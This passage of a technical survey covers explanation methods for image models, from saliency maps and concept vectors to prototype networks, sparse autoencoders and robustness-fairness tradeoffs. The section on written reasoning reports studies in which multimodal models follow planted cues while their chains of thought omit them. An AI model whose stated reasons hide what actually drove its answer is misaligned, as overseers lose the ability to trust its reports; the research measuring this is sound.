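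Attribution methods with reasonable properties can still disagree. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley method gives each input half, because it switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the resulting changes in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

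### Grad-CAM and LIME

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. For each feature k, the layer has a grid Aᵏ that records how strongly the feature is present in each cell. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature and then combines the grids:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Z is the number of cells, so wₖ is the average effect that a small increase in feature k has on the class score. Suppose two features have weights of 0.5 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A cell where they are 1 and 2 scores −1.5, which the formula replaces with 0, so the map leaves out evidence against the class. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. With a 7 by 7 grid and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

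LIME needs no access to the network's weights. It approximates the model near one image with a simpler one, called a local surrogate:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies with different patches hidden, and record the model's probability for the class in each.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
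4. Highlight the patches with the largest weights in the linear model.

A linear surrogate cannot represent every kind of reasoning. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if at least one eye is visible and 0.1 if neither is. A surrogate fitted equally to all four combinations of visible and hidden eyes gives each eye a weight of 0.4. When both eyes are visible, a user might conclude that hiding one would lower the probability to 0.5, but it would stay at 0.9.

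### Replacing the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that a method should pass before anyone relies on it. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of a trained network should change when random numbers replace them.
2. Some maps barely change.
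3. Those maps therefore do not explain what the network has learned.

The researchers replaced an ImageNet network's weights in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared the new maps with the originals after each stage. They also tested smaller networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothing.

| Method | Effect of random weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
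| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation (keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network) | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (multiplies the previous two maps) | Almost none | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Looks similar, but positive and negative scores change places | Mixed |

The result in the last row occurs because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, which leaves a noisy copy of the picture even when the gradient is random. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had replaced several blocks of weights, and a viewer could have mistaken it for an explanation. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network, produced maps that looked much like those of guided backpropagation.

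In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, although these networks had learned no real connection between the shapes and the labels.

Failures depend on the data as well as the method. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) found that five of eight methods failed the weight test on one medical dataset and two failed on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects to the first premise because of this dependence on data. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, maps of a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. When the paper instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined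 the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

This objection weakens the general case against guided backpropagation. But the method's maps of the ImageNet network still did not respond when the network lost everything it had learned, so nobody could have used them to find a fault in its training.

Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a program that drew a different random pattern for every set of weights would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a network designed to be interpretable, and took the large changes in the network's maps as a sign that they highlight the parts of the image the model uses, but the changes show only that the maps depend on the weights.

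### Deleting pixels

A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. It removes the highest-scoring pixels in a heat map first and records how fast the class probability falls. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall steeply. The test can also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first, and the probability should then stay high for longer.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) did both with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. It blanked out 196 patches one by one and computed the area under each curve. These are its ImageNet results:

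| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM (the paper's own) | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM has the largest difference, but AGCAM does slightly better when the most important patches are removed first. The best-scoring method can therefore depend on the test, and papers use different tests. *DAVE* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, while *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses several versions, including one that tracks accuracy instead of probability.

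The main flaw of deletion tests is that they create images unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the network's score may fall for that reason alone. If a map wrongly marks the grass behind a dog as important, black squares on the grass may still lower the score for "dog", and the map will then appear faithful. Filling the holes with blur or an average colour only makes the images unfamiliar in another way. Retraining the network on images with holes would make them familiar, but the test would then measure a different network.

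Other tests measure how much of a heat map lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. They avoid strange images but assume that the model bases its prediction on the object. If a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, a faithful map also highlights the leaf and gets a lower score.

A heat map can faithfully explain a wrong answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested maps for multimodal models by inserting parts of the image in order of importance. On one benchmark, the best method scored 0.603 when the model's answer was right and 0.591 when it was wrong.

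### Newer networks, same difficulty

Most of the early evidence came from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. Grad-CAM and related methods were less robust on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, gave stable maps but located objects poorly. It also produces the same map for every class, so it cannot show why a model predicted "cat" rather than "dog".

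*HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on ten network designs and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers. The paper proposes its own replacement, so its findings about rival methods need independent confirmation.

Faithfulness correlation, a popular measure, performed poorly in both papers. To compute it, a program hides random groups of pixels and checks whether hiding groups with a higher total attribution lowers the score more. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that the measure hardly distinguished between methods. In *HiLRP*, it was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where it could be computed.

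### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Users often read a positive attribution as a sign that more of a feature would raise the score, and a zero as a sign that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither conclusion is safe for a large class of methods. Two functions of one input show the problem:

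- A(x) = x/2
- B(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x above it

Two functions of a single input x, A and B, can both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1. But a slight increase in x from 2 may raise A and lower B. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which function produced it.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley's averaging, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple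 bends outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two ways the model might behave near an image. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first kind of behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Any rule that uses only the attribution then satisfies

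sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models in the set, so it does not show that every map is wrong. Ordinary training might produce mostly models whose attributions are informative. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient if the change in question is small enough.

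To see whether training helps, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They tested whether heat maps could show if raising a pixel's value would raise the network's output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Every method they tried performed close to random guessing, including gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. The test was hard because a single pixel rarely matters much, and people read heat maps by region. The proof extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test regions.

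If the user already suspects that a model relies on a particular feature, such as a watermark, a more reliable approach is to change that feature many times and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect a given sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

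### Whether maps help people judge a prediction

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, with the names hidden, and chose the correct class. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Task | Model was right | Model was wrong |
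|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Believed the prediction, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class of four, bird species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Chose the correct class of four, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

Guessing would give 25% in the four-way task, so the maps were almost no help when the model was wrong. Participants still valued explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

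The participants were not bird experts, and 50 people is a small sample. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. That criticism mainly concerns models that compare an image with parts of training images, and the four-way choice does not require such ratings.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested how well heat maps locate disease. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that they compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions and every method did worse. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its maps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

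A heat map that highlights the wrong place may still be faithful to the model, because the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image. Either way, the map is little help to a doctor who wants to know where the disease is. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* recommends using a model trained to locate or outline the abnormality instead.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

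In the best-known success of heat maps, from 2016, LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps also help users who do not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class in each dataset. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time.

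When an image contained a tag, the maps usually highlighted it, even for normal networks that ignored it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps' similarity to a perfect map of the tag was 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.41 to 0.81 for those that did not. For gradient maps of dogs, the normal network scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. An engineer could therefore have wrongly concluded that a normal network relied on the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

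The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a network that classifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Told about possible shortcuts | Normal network | Network with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | No | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | No | 4 | 3 |
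| Predictions only | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | Yes | 4 | 3 |

Participants who saw the maps were slightly warier of the faulty network, though the effect was statistically significant only for those who had not been told about shortcuts. Most still did not reject the network, as their median scores were no lower than 3, the middle of the scale. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw explanations based on named concepts, which the next section covers.

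*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in response to the earlier study, that some methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. The earlier study's figures are consistent with this. On images without a tag, three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for normal and faulty networks, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But maps from two normal networks might also differ, and a hospital that has bought one model has no fault-free copy to compare it with.

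Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who suspect that a model relies on a visible shortcut, such as a tag, to compute heat maps on images that contain it, for the class they think it leads the model to predict. Because these maps can raise false alarms, engineers should also cover the tag and check whether the prediction changes.

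## Explanations through concepts and internal features

A heat map shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction lies, but not which property of that region mattered. If a map highlights a zebra's flank, the network may be responding to the stripes, the colours or the outline of the body. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test for one named concept at a time, such as "striped".

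### Testing a network for a concept

When an image passes through a layer with m units, it produces a list of m numbers, called activations. One can treat this list as a point in a space with m dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. To measure how "striped" affects the class "zebra", a user does the following:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
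2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its border, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved along v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

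Step 4 uses the gradient of the class score h with respect to the activations a:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

In a layer with two units, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph be (2, −1). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the concept scores 0.9. The final score does not depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph would score 1.

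Even a vector made from random photographs may score highly by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs in step 1. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. This test rejected a "dotted" vector that had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

The method confirmed that "red" mattered for fire engines and showed that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the network had no gender labels. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 scored highly for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and this score suggested a likely cause.

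Kim and colleagues also checked the method against a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on the picture. The concept scores closely matched what this test showed. Fifty people who saw heat maps instead were asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

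Concept scores also did best in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, but only with participants who knew about possible shortcuts. A user has to think of a concept before testing it, so the method can miss a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### Concepts that occur together

A concept vector may represent more than its label suggests. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes. One class, "striped triangles", depended only on stripes and triangles. Only those two concepts scored highly for the class when every colour was equally common for every shape, but "red" also scored highly when triangles were the only red shapes.

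The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red could still have raised the score slightly. Either way, a user who took the high score to mean the class depended on colour would be wrong. The significance test does not detect this error, because a correlated concept can score highly in every repetition.

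When two concepts often appear together in photographs, their vectors can be hard to separate. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a finding by Erogullari and colleagues in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and moving an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair. One remedy is to adjust the vectors after training until they are perpendicular. A more direct check is to make images that contain only one of the concepts and observe the network's output.

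The choice of layer also affects the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts and six classes on an ImageNet network. For 14% of the results, at least a quarter of the layers differed from the others in whether the concept raised or lowered the class score.

Some concepts are also hard to capture. In a network that detects melanoma, classifiers trained to separate images showing medical concepts from random images were only 50% to 65% accurate. Replacing the random images with ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60% to 75%, compared with 80% to 90% for irrelevant features such as rulers. If a classifier is barely better than chance, its vector is weak evidence about the concept it is named after.

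### Rudin's case for understandable models

Concept vectors describe networks that were not designed to be interpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on such descriptions in areas like medicine and criminal justice, and should instead use models that are interpretable from the start. A description short enough to read leaves out much of what a large network computes, so it may be wrong about a particular case.

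*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, a single error may be unacceptable.

The argument also depends on accuracy, since a hospital would not want a scan reader that is easier to understand but misses more tumours. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues that it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary, and that most people do not try to build an alternative. Kim and colleagues object that switching may be burdensome for anyone who already has an accurate model. Researchers have tested two designs to see whether interpretable vision models can be accurate enough.

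### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images, called prototypes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how it classifies an image:

1. The network turns the image into a coarse grid of features.
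2. It measures the distance between each prototype and each cell of the grid, and converts the distances into a similarity score for each prototype.
3. It multiplies the similarity scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class.

For example, a bird's head might have a similarity of 4 to one prototype from a clay-coloured sparrow, and its wing bars a similarity of 2 to another. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 6. If the only other species scores 2.5, the network gives the sparrow a probability of 97%. The user can see the matching patches and check the sum.

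Chen and colleagues report that their prototype network was about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes. Combining several prototype networks matched the accuracy of some of the best deep models of the time, but it gives a user many more comparisons to check.

The sum is easy to follow, but the similarity scores come from a deep network. Two patches that are close in its feature space may not look alike to a person, and even when they do, the user cannot tell whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that in earlier prototype networks the features in one grid cell can depend on the entire image, not just the displayed patch. A match labelled "head" may therefore depend partly on the branch behind the bird. To limit this, they restrict how much of the image each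 cell can draw on.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues add in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) that prototypes are often repetitive. For example, five prototypes of a bird's head explain less than three that show the head, the wing and the tail.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses only those predictions to give its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes this as

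ŷ = f(g(x))

In the model f(g(x)), g turns the image x into concept values, such as "bone spurs present", and f turns these into a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis. A doctor can correct a concept value and see the prediction change. If severity is 0.5 + 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint), and g gives values of 0.9 and 0.2, the predicted severity is 2.5. A doctor who sees no spurs can set the first value to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.7.

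The 2020 paper found that these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Ordinary networks trained to predict the concepts as a side task made fewer errors than either, but correcting a concept in such a network has no effect on its answer. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out that training needs concept labels, which may not exist for a given task.

The main objection is that the concept values can carry extra information, called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines f as receiving the values that g predicts, not true yes-or-no labels. If f and g are trained together, g could therefore output 0.95 for "bone spurs" on X-rays from one hospital and 0.85 on X-rays from another. A doctor would read both values as "yes", but f can use the difference as a shortcut.

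Engineers can reduce this risk by training f separately on the true labels, so that it never learns to use such differences. An ordinary bottleneck only requires that each internal value predict its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training the model to predict each value from its concept, which discourages the value from carrying other information.

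Leakage also complicates the accuracy comparison. A short list of concepts may omit information that the task needs, and a model can recover the lost accuracy by leaking that information through its concept predictions. Matching an ordinary network's accuracy therefore supports Rudin's argument only if the concepts also match their labels.

There is some evidence that concept bottleneck models do not base their concepts on the relevant parts of the image. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That study used post hoc explanation methods, which can themselves be wrong. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Raman and colleagues similarly found that these models sometimes predict a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object.

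### Individual units and circuits

Researchers have also studied what the units inside an ordinary network respond to. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the places where a unit is active with places people have labelled. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a dog's head covers 80, and the two areas share 60, their overlap is 60 of the 120 pixels they cover together, or 0.5. A unit that overlaps well with dogs' heads across many images gets the label "dog's head".

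A circuit is a group of connected units that together compute something. For example, a unit that responds to cars might have positive weights from units that respond to windows above and wheels below. To trace a circuit, researchers need to know what its units respond to.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand 767 single units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly did, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. The examples were either real photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate the unit strongly.

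With real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images helped less for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, even though the largest had 89 million weights to GoogLeNet's 6.8 million and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones, so people had learned what activates a unit most strongly but not how it usually behaves.

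Geirhos and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualisations can also mislead. The program that generates them can produce images unlike any photograph, so it may find a pattern that strongly activates a unit but has little to do with how the unit responds to real pictures.

### Editing features with sparse autoencoders

Single units may be hard to interpret because features overlap in superposition, and sparse autoencoders try to separate them. For a list of activations x, a common version computes

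c = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x ≈ W₂c + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The list c has many more entries than x. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals.

A researcher can test what a feature does by changing its entry in c and rebuilding x. If a feature seems to represent water, setting it to zero should make a bird classifier less likely to misclassify a land bird on a lake as a water bird. This test gives stronger evidence than a set of example images because it shows whether the feature affects the output.

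Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on CLIP in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Suppressing chosen features improved results on CelebA and on Waterbirds, the dataset in which backgrounds are a shortcut. It also helped against typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to a picture. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

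However, the researchers could steer the effects of only 10% to 15% of the features, about the same share as for CLIP's original units. The autoencoder provided thousands more steerable features because it had more features in total. An engineer who finds a feature that seems to represent a hospital tag should therefore check that editing it changes the prediction.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP by multiplying every active feature by the same number γ. It then rebuilds the activations and subtracts the unamplified version, which leaves (γ − 1)·W₂c as the direction of the edit. The method needs no labels. But because it treats all active features alike, an improvement would not show that any single feature has the meaning a person gives it.

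### Reasons that a model writes

Multimodal models can explain an answer in words, often by writing out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. The text is easy to read, but it may omit something the model based its answer on.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested this by adding cues to 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. The cue favoured the right answer in one version of each question and the wrong answer in the other. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside an option. Others were in the image, such as a hint written on the picture or a thicker box around one object. The researchers examined the reasoning where the answer had changed with the cue, so they knew the cue had affected the answer.

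Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers cited the cues far more often than other models, whose rate was close to zero. They still cited image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never cited the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

On Waterbirds, every model cited the background as a reason for its answer at a significant rate. On CelebA, many models mentioned gender, but none cited it as a reason for their answer about hair colour. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models leave out cues that would seem like unreasonable justifications. The CelebA result is less certain than the results with added cues because it compares different photographs rather than two versions of the same photograph, so the models may have done worse on blond men partly because those pictures were harder.

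A model that mentions a cue may still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, about the colour of a polygon. They used 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues. They first added marks to the image that favoured a wrong answer, and later added a text hint that also favoured a wrong answer.

| Result in 50 scenes | Misleading image marks | Marks and misleading text |
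|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Chose it without mentioning any cue | 40 | 6 |

Counting only unmentioned cues would suggest that the model had improved, although it made more errors. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers in the last column, 35 mentioned only the text hint and eight mentioned the image marks. The pattern varied between models. Three of the four tested on polygons made more errors overall but fewer errors with unmentioned cues.

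Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not make it more reliable. In 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues in 39 of them. In 65 recoloured photographs, the share of answers that followed the cues rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Planted cues are artificial, so *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead used an image editor to delete one ordinary object, such as a backpack, from a picture and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes, so it is 0.3 if the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The researchers then computed the correlation between this shift and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. A correlation of zero would mean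 that explanations mentioned objects with a large effect on the answer probabilities no more often than objects with a small one.

| When the model wrote its explanation | Average correlation, A-OKVQA | Average correlation, SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| After answering | 0.303 | 0.264 |

The averages cover eight open models on two sets of questions about pictures. All eight had higher correlations when they explained their answers afterwards than when they reasoned first. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, but the test doesn't measure that. It measures only whether the explanation mentions the object, and a model that has already answered can tailor its explanation to that answer.

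The explanations looked much better under a simpler measure, which counts a failure only if removing the object changes the model's top answer and the explanation omits the object. Average scores ranged from 89.5% to 95.1%. In a control test, removing an object changed one model's answer in 9.4% of cases, so that model would have scored 90.6% even if its explanations had never mentioned the object.

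The editing itself had a smaller effect. That model's probabilities moved by an average of 0.035 when the researchers told the editor to leave everything in place, compared with 0.096 when the editor removed an object. Mistakes in the edits or in judging the explanations could have lowered the correlations, and a manual check of 141 examples found a faulty edit or description in 12%. Even so, the highest average correlation, 0.303, means the size of the shift accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an explanation mentions the object.

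## How robustness, fairness and explanation affect one another

Training a model to resist attacks also changes its accuracy on each class and how its heat maps look. Researchers have proved some claims about these side effects, but only for very simple models. In deep networks, they have observed only tendencies, some of which depend on how engineers train or test the network.

### Hard classes lose more accuracy

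*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
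| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, so its robust accuracy was zero for every class. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy much more for cars than for cats, which opened a gap. On unaltered images, adversarial training lowered accuracy for both classes and widened the gap between them from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

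The gap on clean images, however, hardly changed as a ratio. The ordinary network made 6.3 times as many errors on cats as on cars, and the robust network made 5.7 times as many. Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rate for both classes, so accuracy fell by more percentage points for cats, which were already harder to classify.

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with TRADES, with ℓ2 attacks and with randomised smoothing, so the effect is not limited to one training method. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes in many networks and attributed them partly to classes having similar features. Adversarial training seemed to widen these gaps. According to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), earlier work found that a larger budget in training makes results vary more between classes.

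### Proofs for simple classifiers

Xu and colleagues also proved that robustness widens a linear classifier's accuracy gap between two normally distributed classes when one is more spread out. Suppose there is a single input, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the easy class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the hard class. The decision boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34 and misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

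An attacker who can move every input by 1 towards the other class in effect shifts the means to −1 and 1. The best border against this attacker is at 0.24, closer to the hard class. On unaltered inputs, the error rate then falls to 1.3% for the easy class and rises to 18.9% for the hard one. This explains only part of the CIFAR-10 result, where adversarial training lowered accuracy on the easy classes too.

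In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied classes with the same spread but different sizes. In one of their examples, one class is 7.4 times as common as the other, and each input has four strong features and 48 weak ones that an attacker can reverse. The best ordinary linear classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 1,000 inputs from either class. The best robust one misclassifies half of the rarer class, even without an attack. It has to ignore the weak features and allow for an attack on the strong ones, so it relies more on which class is common.

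In this model, robustness always widens the accuracy gap between the classes when they differ in size. When they are the same size, it lowers accuracy equally for both. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so unequal class sizes cannot explain the gaps there. Hu, Wu and colleagues also found that class size affects the gap differently when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The conflict has therefore been proved only for certain kinds of data, not for image classification in general.

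### What the corrections cost

Xu and colleagues' correction, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), starts from an adversarially trained network and measures its errors on each class with held-out images. It then gives more weight to classes with unusually high error on unaltered images, and trains against larger image changes for classes that are easy to attack. Extra weight alone was not enough, because when the researchers increased the weight on resisting attacks for deer, the network became more stable on deer but misclassified more of the unaltered pictures.

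*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compared several corrections on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Its own method, ABSLD, trains a network to imitate the probabilities of a larger robust network, and makes those probabilities more decisive for hard classes. RSLAD also trains a network to imitate a robust one, but does not adjust for hard classes.

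| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| FRL | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| WAT, which gives more weight to the worst class | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

FRL and WAT raised worst-class robust accuracy by 11 to 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by two to three points. Average robust accuracy hardly changed, so the gap did not narrow simply because other classes got worse. Much of ABSLD's apparently greater advantage over standard training comes from the larger network it imitates. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD gained 5.5 points on the worst class and lost one point on average. With each of the three methods, the worst class remained 16 to 19 points below the average.

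*DAFA* (2024) argues that a correction works better if it moves the border between a hard class and the classes most similar to it, rather than its borders with distant classes. For cats, this would mean adjusting the border with dogs more than the border with ships.

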